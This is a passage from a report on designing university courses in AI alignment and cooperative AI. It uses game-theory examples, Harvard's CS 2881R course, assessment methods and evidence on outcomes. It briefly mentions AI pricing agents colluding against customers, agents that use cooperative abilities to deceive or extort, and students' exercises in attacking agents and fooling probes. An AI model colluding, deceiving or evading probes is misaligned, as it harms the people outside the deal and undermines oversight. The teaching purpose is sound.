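- With no history, they would hoard, because nobody can retaliate.
- With a 90 per cent chance and some history, they might cooperate or hoard, since both are stable.

The last prediction is the most instructive because almost any result would fit it, so students can't claim to have confirmed the theory if the agents cooperate in that case. Cooperation in either of the first two cases would be more informative, since something other than the threat of retaliation would have to explain it.

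The students then change one thing. They might replace glove orders with the words "cooperate" and "defect" to test whether the model is repeating textbook answers. Or they might replace one agent with a model from another company, since two copies of the same model may cooperate only because they reason alike. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between providers and between generations of models, and *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports differences among models from Chinese labs. Students should therefore not generalize from one model to all AI agents.

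It should not become a claim about people either. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), five small open models played either with a fixed partner or with partners that changed between rounds. None matched the human rate of cooperation in either setting. The study could also be a second assignment, in which students predict the effect of changing partners before they test it.

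Students should repeat each condition often enough to see how much the results vary by chance; *The Memory Curse* repeated each setting only three times. These agents respond to the history in the prompt, but their underlying model does not change between games. So to study learning from reward, graduate students can write a small program that learns the game from scratch and compare its results with the language model's.

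### Promises, rules and votes

In the original glove example, a promise to order 100 boxes is hard to trust because each agent gains by breaking it. A deposit could make it credible. If the other hospital keeps its promise, a hospital that hoards gets 33 spare boxes worth $667 for an extra $467, a profit of $200. So if each hospital loses a deposit of more than $200 when it orders over 100 boxes, both can safely keep their promises.

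But this deposit might not be enough to get the hospitals to start cooperating. Say each needed box is worth $30. A hospital that orders 100 while the other orders 200 loses $1,000 worth of needed gloves and saves only $367, so it is $633 worse off than if it had hoarded too. With a deposit between $200 and $633, it is stable for both hospitals to keep the promise, and also for both to hoard. Only a deposit above $633 makes keeping the promise the better choice whatever the other hospital does. Students can work this out from the table of orders, and doing so teaches them to check whether a rule removes a bad outcome or only adds a good one.

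Commitment can also make things worse. If two agents are dividing 200 boxes, the first to commit to taking 150 may force the other to accept 50. Each agent then has a reason to commit before it knows what the other needs, and if both commit to 150, they can't reach a deal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks* has participants invent examples of such a commitment race.

Mechanism design studies how to set the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result. The deposit and a cap on orders are small examples. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure* compares opponent shaping, which influences other agents from inside the game, with mechanism design, which requires control over the game itself. The supplier in the glove market has that control but may not want to use it, because hoarding raises its income by $200.

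Where nobody is in charge, agents might rely on norms instead. For example, an agent could refuse to deal with a hoarder, but it would need to know who the hoarder is. The curriculum therefore includes proposals for agent IDs, which would let others check an agent's identity and past behaviour.

Social choice studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose three wards choose among glove brands A, B and C. Each ward gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second, and ties go to the brand that comes first in the alphabet. Ward 1 prefers A, then C, then B. Wards 2 and 3 prefer B, then A, then C. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie with 4 points each, so A wins.

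Ward 3 can do better by lying. If it ranks C second instead of A, A falls to 3 points and B wins with 4. This solves one of the curriculum's optional exercises, which is to show that such a voting rule is not strategyproof, meaning that voters can sometimes gain by lying. The problem becomes more practical when agents vote on people's behalf. A busy ward manager probably wouldn't look for a useful lie, but an agent told to get the manager's favourite brand could try every ranking in an instant.

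### Large populations and help for people

With a hundred agents, students can no longer reason about each pair. They need to look for patterns such as feedback loops, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. For example, 100 hospitals might each need 100 boxes a month from a supplier with 10,000. One month, only 9,000 boxes arrive and every hospital gets 90. Each hospital's agent concludes that it receives nine-tenths of what it orders, so the next month it orders 111 to get 100.

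Supply is back to normal by then, but the orders now total 11,111 boxes. The supplier again fills nine-tenths of each order, so every hospital gets 100. The agents' rule has worked, so they keep ordering 111. The shortage lasted only a month, but orders continue to exceed supply indefinitely. If each agent also aims for 5 per cent more than it needs, its orders grow by 5 per cent every month. No agent has lied, and testing one agent alone would not reveal the problem.

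The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Large and Complex Systems of Agents* suggests that game theory is better suited to a few agents with a lot at stake, and complex systems theory to huge numbers of small interactions. Students can simulate the phantom shortage in a spreadsheet and then look for the smallest change that stops it, starting with publishing the true stock. Students who want a project on language models can read *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which shows the scale this research has reached.

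The last topic is how AI can help people cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Human Cooperation* starts with the AI Economist, a research project in which one learning system sets taxes while simulated workers learn how to respond. The project assumes that people already agree on what taxes are for. Two other systems address disagreement. Polis maps the opinions of a large group, and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements that a divided group might accept.

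A class could use both approaches on a real dispute, such as how to share gloves between the hospitals and the small clinic. Students would map where the sides agree, have a model draft a compromise, and then ask whom it serves. A draft acceptable to both hospitals may leave out the clinic if the clinic wasn't invited to take part.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The report by Hammond and colleagues is the best single reading for such a course, and four of the curriculum's eight parts assign sections of it. The three types of failure it describes differ in the agents' incentives.

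The hospitals that hoard gloves are in conflict, while glove makers' agents that keep prices high are colluding against their customers. Miscoordination can happen even when agents want the same result, for example when one hospital agent sends the gloves to the loading bay and another sends the porter to the ward.

Students can see why the distinction matters by asking what would happen if the agents could message each other. One message to the porter would solve the miscoordination. Messages alone would not end the hoarding, because each agent would still gain by breaking its word, and they would make the collusion easier. A developer who treats every group failure as a lack of communication would therefore make collusion worse.

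Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples here are this report's own:

| Risk factor | Example in the glove market |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Only the supplier knows how much stock is left |
| Network effects | One agent's false report of a shortage spreads to all the others |
| Selection pressures | Hospitals keep whichever agent gets the most gloves, so hoarders multiply |
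| Destabilising dynamics | Orders grow each month in response to a shortage that has ended |
| Commitment problems | Neither hospital can trust the other's promise |
| Emergent agency | A group of agents acts as if it had a goal that no single agent has |
| Multi-agent security | A fraudster splits a theft into steps that each look harmless to the agent doing them |

The list is a good checklist for analysing a case, but it is less useful for predicting which failure will happen, because one factor can contribute to several failures. For example, if the supplier hides how much stock it has, two agents might hoard out of fear or fail to coordinate an order they both want.

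### When more cooperation is worse

Students who have spent weeks trying to make agents cooperate should then see a case where they ought to want the opposite. Two glove makers each use an agent to set prices. A box costs $7 to make, and customers need 200 boxes in total:

- If both agents charge $9, each sells 100 boxes and earns $200.
- If both charge $10, each earns $300.
- If one charges $9 and the other $10, the cheaper one sells all 200 boxes and earns $400, and the other earns nothing.

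This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means keeping the price at $10. The threshold for the grim trigger is (400 − 300)/(400 − 200), which is again 0.5. The same patience and threat of retaliation that could stop two hospitals from hoarding can therefore also sustain a cartel.

The makers gain $200 together, and their customers pay $200 more. If the higher price drives anyone away, the customers lose more than the makers gain. Say a small clinic used to buy ten of the boxes and will pay at most $9.50 for each. At $10 it buys none, so the makers sell 190 boxes and gain only $170. The other customers pay $190 more, and the clinic loses ten boxes that were worth $5 more to it than they cost, so the customers lose $195 in total.

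The two selling agents would get top marks on a test that measures only how well they do together. The foundation concedes, in its part on back-fire risks, that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion. They differ in how they affect people outside the agreement, so every assignment on cooperation should require students to list those people and count what they gain or lose.

Many of the abilities that support cooperation are dual-use, meaning they can help or harm. An agent could use the ability to make binding commitments for threats as well as promises. Understanding what others believe can help it explain itself or deceive them, and it could use the power to punish cheats for extortion. *Cooperation*, on the AI Safety Book website for Hendrycks's textbook, adds that mechanisms for cooperation among AI systems could lead them to favour each other over humans.

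The usual response is to develop protective technology before dangerous technology. In cooperative AI, the two are often hard to tell apart, as the curriculum acknowledges. Methods for detecting collusion seem fairly safe to develop. Better opponent shaping is more doubtful, since a misaligned agent could use it on everyone it meets.

### A separate course or a unit?

The main argument for a separate course is that the subject takes time to teach. Students have to learn to find an equilibrium before they can see why learning agents might miss it, and they need both before they can judge an experiment. A week in an alignment course would teach them the terms "collusion" and "miscoordination" but give them little practice in telling them apart. The full curriculum takes 27 hours even with most of the mathematics left out.

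On the other hand, few universities have someone who could teach a whole course, and an elective on cooperation would attract even fewer students than one on alignment. Other courses also cover much of the material already. A student at Carleton can already study voting, auctions and fair division, and would only repeat them in a new course.

A cooperative AI unit should not be the same in an alignment course as in a game theory course, because the students have different gaps. Alignment students have usually worked with language models but may not know any game theory, and they tend to study one system at a time. Game theory students know about equilibria, but their course typically assumes that players are rational and doesn't require them to consider how a real model was trained.

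This report proposes a three-week unit in the alignment course as the minimum. Week one would cover the glove table and the repeated game, week two the experiment with language-model agents, and week three collusion and the deposit. In a game theory course, two weeks might be enough, with one on why learning agents can fail to find cooperation and one on the experiment. Both versions leave out social choice, large populations and AI as an aid to human cooperation, which students can study through the foundation's free materials.

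A separate graduate seminar makes sense where a lecturer does research in the field, as at Waterloo, Singapore and Carnegie Mellon. Larson's seminar ends with alignment and RLHF, which gives students who came for either subject a reason to learn the other. This suggests a way to attract enough students even if few would enrol for cooperative AI alone. A lecturer copying the seminar could replace one of the two weekly papers with a problem set during the first month, so that students can check the game theory in later papers themselves.

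## How can a university build and run such teaching?

A university can teach these topics as units inside existing courses, as one elective, or as a sequence of courses leading to a minor or a master's degree. The figures in the table are this report's rough estimates, based partly on the grants described earlier and on Harvard's experience.

| | Units in existing courses | One elective | Minor or master's degree |
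|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Existing lecturers, and one person to write the material | One lecturer, and one teaching assistant for every 15 to 20 students doing research projects | Three or more lecturers, usually from several departments, and a director |
| **Approval** | Often none | Up to a term as a trial, up to a year as a permanent course | One to two years for a degree, often less for a minor |
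| **Extra cost** | A few weeks of one lecturer's time | $30,000 to $50,000 for the lecturer's time, and up to about $12,000 for computing | Several salaries, partly recovered from fees |
| **Reach** | Everyone on the course, for three to six hours | 20 to 70 students a year, for about 100 hours | 15 to 40 students a year, for up to a year of full-time study |

Only units reach programmers who would never choose a course on AI safety. They can also start almost immediately, since a lecturer in reinforcement learning can add the three glove reports next term without asking anyone. But lecturers who don't know the subject may teach it badly, or drop it when they run short of time. One person should therefore write the exercise and model answers for all the lecturers, and the department should put a question on the topic in the exam.

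An elective gives students time for a project. Many departments keep a course number for one-off topics, so a lecturer can try out a course before seeking permanent approval. Penn's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* is a graduate topics course that Aaron Roth, a theoretical computer scientist, is teaching this autumn. It starts by treating RLHF as a problem of combining many people's preferences. Students learn Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of ranking three or more options from voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Later topics include debate between AI systems, the off-switch game and what happens when AI systems compete to be chosen. An elective's weakness is that it may disappear when its lecturer leaves.

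A minor or a degree is harder to cancel and has room for both alignment and cooperative AI, but it takes the longest to build. A university that designs one before anyone has taught the material will probably have to redesign it. This report recommends starting with units and an elective in the same year, and leaving the degree until the elective has run twice and at least two people can teach it.

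### Harvard's first course, autumn 2025

Harvard's CS 2881R is the best-documented elective of this kind. When Boaz Barak first offered it, 274 people filled in an interest form. Barak capped the class to keep discussion workable and computing affordable. According to *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, applicants had until early August to complete an entry task, replicating a variant of the emergent misalignment experiment with up to $40 each for computing. The staff weighed their scores on the task along with their interest and background. The class ended up with about 65 students.

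The class met once a week for two and three-quarter hours, often with a guest lecturer. Most weeks, a group of about four volunteers gave a 15-minute talk on an experiment they had run on that week's topic. These talks took a lot of work but earned no credit.

Most of the graded work was in two projects. In the first, students replicated one of five suggested papers with a change, such as using another model or prompting it differently. In the second, groups of two to four wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. They could extend a replication or attempt something more open-ended. About two weeks after receiving the assignment, each group had to meet a teaching fellow (Harvard's term for a teaching assistant) and write a one-page proposal.

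One project in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden trait, such as a liking for owls, by training on seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Two other groups looked for ways to identify an unknown model by asking it as few questions as possible.

The computing was cheap. The course offered each group about $50 for computing on the first project and $500 on the second. If 65 students form 22 groups, the total is at most $12,100, and most groups used much less than they were offered.

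Staff time was the larger requirement. The course had four teaching fellows, or one for every 16 students. Most groups wanted to meet the head teaching fellow, who was the most committed to AI safety and had to limit each meeting to 30 minutes. Meeting 22 groups once takes 11 hours at that length. The head fellow also collected project ideas from outside researchers, but only about five groups used them. The fellow concluded that the course had depended on staff willing to give it a lot of time.

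### What the students thought

In the official evaluation, Harvard (2025) received replies from 44 of the 65 students, though fewer answered each question. They rated the course from 1 to 5:

| | Course | Department mean |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Readings and other materials | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 3.59 | 3.68 |

These ratings measure satisfaction rather than learning, but they help show which parts of the course to copy. Students praised the guest speakers, the up-to-date readings and the projects. Feedback was the only one of these four categories rated below the department's average. Nine of 32 students rated it fair or unsatisfactory, and several wrote that they had received very little feedback.

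Many of the other complaints were about late instructions. The projects weren't on the syllabus when the term began, so one student had an extra team project they hadn't planned for. Another complained that requirements or deadlines had sometimes changed with less than a week to go. The final project began in early November and was due on 3 December. The course used Slack for messages, Perusall for readings, Google Forms for submissions and a personal website for the syllabus.

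Students disagreed about the technical level. Barak had asked for proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, but one student wrote that the course "doesn't use any real math". Others wanted problem sets or more on interpretability. Ten of 32 students found the course easy or very easy, while five found it difficult. Students spent an average of about five and a half hours a week on it outside class. During the term, Barak wondered in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* whether the balance was right, since the experiments were technical but the lectures were sometimes more "philosophical". He also found it hard to fit weekly homework into such a course.

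The most serious criticism came from a student who wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student wanted more time to question the guests and more whole-class discussion. The student also thought that posting almost every session on YouTube kept discussion from becoming controversial, and that seating at group tables made it harder to talk across the room.

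Few of the others seem to have felt constrained, since 27 of the 29 who answered were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. Those answers don't settle the matter, because students who already share the speakers' assumptions have less to be uncomfortable about. The criticism deserves an answer even if only one person made it, especially because the instructor worked for a company whose models the class was studying.

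### The instructor's ties to OpenAI

Barak's job at OpenAI gave students access to people and tools that few lecturers could offer. He obtained credits for OpenAI's models and brought in several of its staff. One student valued hearing the kinds of conversations that happen inside the labs. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak explains that he also knows which OpenAI colleagues would suit a particular lecture. This helped because he wanted each session to build on the previous ones instead of being a stock talk.

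The student feared that the class would treat unproven industry research as fact. A critic online worried that a lecturer close to OpenAI would focus on short-term harms that embarrass companies and neglect the danger of AI that improves itself. The critic pointed out that OpenAI's alignment team says it wants to develop such AI.

Barak disclosed the conflict in the syllabus, told students whom to contact if it troubled them, and encouraged them to use models from several companies. He said he would count it a success if graduates went to work for governments, non-profits or OpenAI's competitors. He had also confirmed seven guests from outside OpenAI. Another commenter thought the arrangement was acceptable as long as the instructor told students that many reasonable people consider it irresponsible to work for a leading AI company.

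The syllabus partly addresses the second fear. Barak spent a whole session on self-improving AI, and the readings included a case against an intelligence explosion. But students can study how fast AI might improve itself without discussing whether companies should pursue self-improving AI.

The seven outside guests do less to address the first fear. Four of them worked for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the other three for organisations that specialise in AI safety. Students therefore hear views from outside OpenAI, but they may still hear only the industry's. OpenAI also has a clear interest in what people believe about economic effects and content policies, and the listed guests for those sessions were its chief economist and someone who worked on its product policy.

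The replication project was probably the course's best protection against uncritical acceptance of published results. A student who has seen a famous result shrink on another model is less likely to trust the next one without checking. The head teaching fellow thought that many AI safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that universities are well placed to find out when those results don't hold.

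This report suggests two additions. After each guest leaves, the class should turn the camera off and spend half an hour discussing the weakest part of the talk. If a project criticises the lecturer's employer, somebody with no ties to an AI company should mark it.

UC San Diego faces the same problem as Harvard. The AI company Thinking Machines gave Wang's students there access to Tinker, its service for training models. According to UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), sponsors do not influence grading, content or academic policies. This statement is useful, but free tools can still lead students to choose the experiments those tools make easy.

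### What changed in autumn 2026

Barak (2026) brought in two academic economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, for the economics session in the second version of the course. The first version had listed OpenAI's chief economist.

The session on self-improving AI moved from October to September and featured Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In October, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, lectured on grading, reward hacking and alignment.

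Barak still puts lectures online, so the student who objected to the cameras would probably object again.

### Marking work that an AI agent could do

Barak encouraged students to use AI as much as they could and expected more ambitious projects in return. The head teaching fellow looked for assignments that are hard to do but easy to check, and found that recreating a paper's main figure worked fairly well. Adding a twist kept students from just running a coding agent on the original code. The fellow warned that better tools might soon make even this too easy, and they probably have by now, since an agent can rerun the code, vary a condition and write a plausible report.

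Professional researchers face the same problem. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, finds in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but they must now submit a video in which one of them explains the work.

A lecturer could easily copy this rule, because an examiner can watch a five-minute video at any time. But a student could read out a script that an AI wrote. The videos work better for a conference, where submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a researcher who can't answer questions about a paper risks embarrassment later. In a course, the examiner has to question students directly.

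This report therefore recommends a short oral defence for every student, even after a group project. Suppose a group trains a small model on insecure code three times and finds that 2, 3 and 7 per cent of its answers are misaligned. Three runs on secure code give 1, 2 and 4 per cent. The averages are 4 and 2.3, so an AI-written report might include the claim that insecure code raised misalignment by about 70 per cent. The examiner asks what happens without the run that gave 7 per cent. The average for insecure code drops to 2.5, and the difference almost disappears. A student who understands the experiment will explain that three runs on each kind of code are too few and know what to run next.

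Copying answers helps students less when each group runs a different variation of the replication. One group might change the judge that scores the answers, another the model, and a third the number of training examples. Each group hands in a prediction with reasons before running anything. The lecturer can give about a third of the marks for a working replication, a third for the prediction and choice of controls, and a third for the defence. A wrong prediction with good reasons should score well, or students will make only safe predictions.

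Oral exams have their own drawbacks. At 15 minutes each, 65 students take about 16 hours, or 33 staff hours with two examiners. Nervous students and those working in a second language may do worse than they deserve, and examiners may differ in strictness. It would help to give examiners a shared list of opening questions and to offer written alternatives to students who need them.

Other courses already test students live or hold them responsible for what an AI writes. Henderson bases 35 per cent of the grade on debates about papers, with two panels most weeks. Niekum uses classroom quizzes that should be easy for anyone who hasn't relied too much on AI. Law students in Stanford's governance course may use AI for their research papers but must disclose how. A single hallucination means a failing grade, which is harsh but makes it clear that students are responsible for checking.

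Universities are starting to require clear rules on students' use of AI. Since September, every syllabus at the University of British Columbia has had to state whether and how students may use generative AI in submitted work, according to UBC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Syllabus Language*. MIT (2026) offers lecturers sample policies for four cases: unrestricted use, use only as a support tool, required use and a complete ban. An alignment course could use more than one. For example, it could ban AI when students fit a reward by hand and require it for the larger version of the exercise.

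### Would the Harvard format work for undergraduates?

The head teaching fellow doubted that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates. The course played down grades and gave loose instructions, so it depended on students who wanted to learn and were willing to give the staff the benefit of the doubt. Late rubrics were tolerable because most of the class worked at graduate level and could guess what the staff expected.

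Some undergraduates still did well. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, who wrote up the first week, were all undergraduates. A final-year student who had never taken a graduate research course told future students that some Python was enough preparation. This year's students include sophomores. But all of them chose a demanding seminar, and most had to pass an entry task. A department that opened the same course to 120 ordinary undergraduates would get more students who need to know exactly what earns a mark.

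An undergraduate version should therefore publish every assignment and rubric in the first week, and replace the entry task with named prerequisites. It also needs smaller, more frequent pieces of work, so that students who can't train a model find out early in the term. Stanford's CS120 is a better template for this, because it sets weekly quizzes on the readings and shortens them as the final project approaches.

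The timetable below is this report's own proposal. It assumes some programming and probability, two classes a week and a weekly lab.

| Week | Topic | Students' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing a target for an AI system | Write three different goals for the glove agent and a test for each |
| 2 | How models are trained | Compare a raw text predictor with an assistant |
| 3 | Learning from preferences | Fit rewards to 50 comparisons by hand, without AI |
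| 4 | Flawed objectives | Find a useless answer that scores well |
| 5 | Unexpected generalisation | Move the coin in a simple game |
| 6 | Evaluation and chance variation | Repeat one experiment five times; propose a project |
| 7 | Emergent misalignment | Read the original study, then two replications |
| 8 | Interpretability | Train a probe and fool it |
| 9 | Oversight of stronger systems | Judge a debate about an unread contract |
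| 10 | Security and misuse | Attack another group's agent, then repair your own |
| 11 | Cooperation: the repeated game | Problem set on the grim trigger |
| 12 | Cooperation between language-model agents | Run the six-condition experiment |
| 13 | Collusion, promises and governance | Choose a deposit and name who could enforce it |
| 14 | Oral defences and posters | Explain the project and answer questions |

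Students get eight weeks for the project, about twice as long as at Harvard. Quizzes could count for 25 per cent, lab work for 30, and the project for 45, including 15 for the defence. At Harvard's ratio of students to teaching assistants, a course with 120 students would need seven or eight assistants. A department with only three assistants could keep the labs and replace the project with a written exam, but students would lose most of the practice in designing experiments.

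### A 30-credit master's degree

The next table is also this report's proposal. Applicants would need to have taken an undergraduate course in machine learning. Each course is worth three US credits unless otherwise noted.

| Term | Course | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Deep learning | Existing course |
| Autumn | Statistics and the design of experiments | Existing course |
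| Autumn | AI alignment | New |
| Autumn | AI security | Existing security course, adapted |
| Spring | Game theory and cooperative AI | New, shared with economics |
| Spring | Evaluation and interpretability laboratory | New |
| Spring | Hazard analysis and safety cases | An engineering department |
| Spring | Governance and ethics | Law, public policy or philosophy |
| Summer | Supervised research or a placement (6 credits) | Staff and outside partners |

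Only three of the eight taught courses are entirely new, which keeps the cost down. The university could offer the new courses as electives while the degree awaits approval, so students would not have to wait two years to take them. Students who complete the autumn courses could receive a certificate and leave for a job.

An 18-credit minor could use undergraduate versions of six of the courses. It would leave out the laboratory and whichever course the student's main degree already covers.

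The summer project will limit how many students the degree can take. If each of 25 students meets a supervisor for an hour every two weeks over 12 weeks, supervisors will spend 150 hours in meetings, plus time reading drafts. The university should set admissions by the number of supervisors it has, since employers want graduates who have already done research under close guidance.

One argument against offering the degree is that a student with a general master's in machine learning and two safety electives would have a wider choice of jobs, and few employers have shown that they want a specialised qualification. The proposed degree reduces the risk of limiting graduates' job options by including ordinary deep learning, statistics and security. If a university can't fill three new courses each year, the two electives are the better choice.

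### Who would teach it, and who would pay?

People who can supervise alignment research are scarce, and universities compete for them with companies and non-profits. But the head teaching fellow at Harvard thought a very similar course could work with less famous guests. Guests can also join by video. Barak finds this works better when the students sit together in a classroom, where he can carry the microphone to whoever has a question.

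A department can also start from what its staff already know. Roth's course at Penn draws heavily on game theory and social choice, which many theorists could teach. A machine-learning lecturer could teach weeks 2 to 9 of the undergraduate timetable, a security specialist week 10 and an economist the rest. One person should attend every class, because students lose track of how the classes connect when each speaker starts from the beginning.

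Neighbouring universities can share a course. MIT students can take Harvard's through an agreement between the two, and anyone can watch its recorded lectures. A lecturer elsewhere could assign a recording as homework and spend class time questioning its arguments. That would give students some of the discussion that the Harvard critic found lacking.

In the longer term, the courses have to produce their own teachers. A university could pay two or three of its best students each year to work through the ARENA exercises over the summer and then teach the labs. These students would know where beginners get stuck, but they couldn't replace senior supervisors because they would lack the experience to judge an ambitious research project.

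Funding is available for a first attempt at such teaching. Coefficient Giving's older grants for individual courses have ended, but one of its grantmakers has invited academics and graduate students at research universities to express interest in running a version of the Harvard seminar. Coefficient Giving may help with administrative costs, and its broader funding call also accepts courses.

Computing is the easier part to fund, since a few thousand dollars is enough for most classes. For larger projects, the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* gives researchers in machine-learning safety free use of 80 A100 GPUs. Its description doesn't mention coursework, so it may suit a master's project that could become a paper, but lecturers can't count on it for weekly homework.

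Teaching assistants are harder to fund because a course needs them every year. Before accepting a grant, a department should decide who will pay them after the grant runs out. If nobody will, the grant would do more good paying someone to write units for existing courses, since those units cost little to keep running.

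## Do students learn what these courses set out to teach?

Before a department commits to paying for an AI safety course every year, it should ask what students learn from it. Four kinds of evidence could help: satisfaction (how much students liked the course), self-reported learning (how much they think they learned), tested skill (what they can do when tested), and later work (what they do after they leave).

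Students' enjoyment, confidence and later jobs may not show what they learned from a course. A student may enjoy the lesson on the hospital's three reports and feel sure they understood it, yet miss the same mistake in a new example. Another may get a job in AI safety that they would have found without the course.

Most of the published evidence concerns students' satisfaction, self-reported learning or later work. Harvard's high student ratings, for instance, measure satisfaction. No alignment course appears to have published before-and-after skill test results, or to have compared its students with similar people who didn't take the course.

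### The seven-week course in Japan

Phan and colleagues' course, which involved no programming, met once a week for three and a half hours. Each session had about 100 minutes of lectures or guest talks. In sessions with group work, teams of five or six students then spent an hour on a set topic, such as how to steer a model, and half an hour presenting their ideas and questioning each other.

In the fourth week, each group chose a known kind of model failure, such as fabricated answers, and presented ways to test for it and one or two remedies. This presentation counted for 30 per cent of the grade. The final project, a plan for finding and reducing a system's risks, counted for 50 per cent, and attendance for 20 per cent.

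At the end, the university sent all 35 students an anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of those, 16 (84 per cent) felt they had at least "somewhat achieved" the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety, and 16 also answered positively about machine-learning fundamentals. On each question, two students chose the lowest option.

Sixteen of the 35 students didn't reply, so the true share who achieved the aim could be anywhere from 46 per cent (16 of 35), if none of those students achieved it, to 91 per cent (32 of 35), if all of them did. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to answer.

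The survey also had no separate rating for planning an evaluation, the skill the course emphasised most. The best sign that students learned this skill is that one of the seven groups later turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. However, those students may have been unusually able to begin with.

The evidence so far shows that a course without programming is feasible and that many students like it, but not how much they learn. Phan and colleagues plan to add quizzes before and after the course and to have the final reports marked against a rubric, which would help measure learning.

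### Confidence before and after ARENA

ARENA reports that all 26 people who finished its London programme in June 2026 filled in surveys before the first day and on the last day. Their average rating of their own competence, on a ten-point scale, rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluating language models.

These are large gains, but participants rated themselves. Most later thought their first ratings had been about right, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make them seem to have learned more than they did.

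Students' confidence is a poor substitute for a test of what they learned. Average confidence at the end of the evaluation week was the highest of the three main technical weeks, yet some participants wanted clearer guidance on how to tell a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Making that distinction is much of what an evaluator needs to know.

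Satisfaction is an even less direct measure of learning. ARENA's previous cohort, taught in January and February, rated its enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10, while the summer cohort gave 8.8. But the average self-reported gain across interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations was almost the same, at 3.2 points in winter and 3.1 in summer. The summer participants slept in rooms without air conditioning during heatwaves and commuted 40 minutes each way, which may explain part of the drop in enjoyment.

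Participants in the summer also estimated that they would have needed about 9.6 weeks to learn the five weeks of material on their own. One said the programme helped mainly by providing the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than by saving time. A university course with deadlines can offer some of that structure and motivation, but measuring how much they help would require a comparison group.

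### What happens to graduates

Programmes outside universities often report how many of their alumni work in AI safety. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited the public claims of 17 such programmes, including ARENA, BlueDot and MATS. None had published a comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programmes.

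The table gives some of the figures. LASR Labs is a research programme that takes 12 to 16 people at a time.

| Programme | People covered | Response rate | Later work | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 26 finishers | 100% | 6 had confirmed jobs in AI safety | All six had their offers before the programme began |
| MATS, first four programmes | About 157 alumni | 46% (72 replies) | 78% of those who replied worked on alignment | The other 85 or so may differ |
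| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 replies | Not given | 83–100% at AI safety organisations, depending on cohort | Successful alumni were more likely to reply |
| BlueDot Impact | More than 10,000 alumni | Not given | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | No definition of "impactful" |
| LASR Labs | Not given | Not given | 90% of alumni in AI safety or security | Appears only in recruitment posts |

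The earlier MATS survey has the same problem as the Japanese one. About 56 of the 72 people who replied (78 per cent) were working on alignment. Depending on what the people who didn't reply were doing, the true share could be anywhere from 36 to 90 per cent. The 78 per cent also includes the 29 per cent of respondents who were doing research independently, which might mean a well-funded project or a gap between jobs.

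The figures from the 2025 survey are less reliable still. The range in the table comes from a breakdown by cohort, some with as few as four people, but the written summary in MATS's analysis gives a different range, 50 to 80 per cent or more. MATS sensibly treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect. In more recent publicity, it says that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

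### How selection inflates the figures

Even a perfect response rate would not show what a programme had caused, because people who get through a competitive selection would often do well anyway. ARENA received 571 applications for its summer programme, and about one applicant in 22 finished it. MATS (2026) made offers to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or about one in 18.

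Suppose a programme admits 100 people, 70 of whom would have found jobs in AI safety without it. If 80 end up in such jobs, the programme can truthfully advertise that 80 per cent of its alumni work in the field, but only ten of them are there because of the programme. If equally good people would otherwise have filled those ten jobs, the programme has not increased the number of people in the field. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on whether its alumni's jobs would have been filled equally well without them.

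In an earlier survey of MATS alumni, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend, which gives some hint of how much selection matters. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. But Ryan Kidd of MATS points out that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety work faster. By that standard, a graduate who would have found the same job a year later still counts as a success.

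*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues from surveys and conversations that past programmes had large effects on people who now work on AI safety. These people know their own histories well, but a survey of people in the field can't measure how many others took the same courses and left. It is therefore better evidence of how people entered the field than of how well a course works.

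Selection can also make a useful test look useless. In three cohorts, MATS found that a coding test helped predict who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them, and its analysis recommends relying on the test less. Huber, Cohen and Staub explain how what they call compensatory selection can produce such a result even when a test does predict success.

For example, suppose a programme marks coding and research out of ten each, and admits anyone with a total of at least 14. An applicant who scores 5 for coding needs at least 9 for research, while one who scores 9 for coding needs only 5. Among those admitted, the weaker coders tend to be the stronger researchers, so they may do as well as the stronger coders. The programme never admitted the applicants who were weak at both, whose results would have shown that coding matters. A master's programme would face the same problem if it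 judged its entry requirements only by the students it admitted.

### Tests that could measure learning

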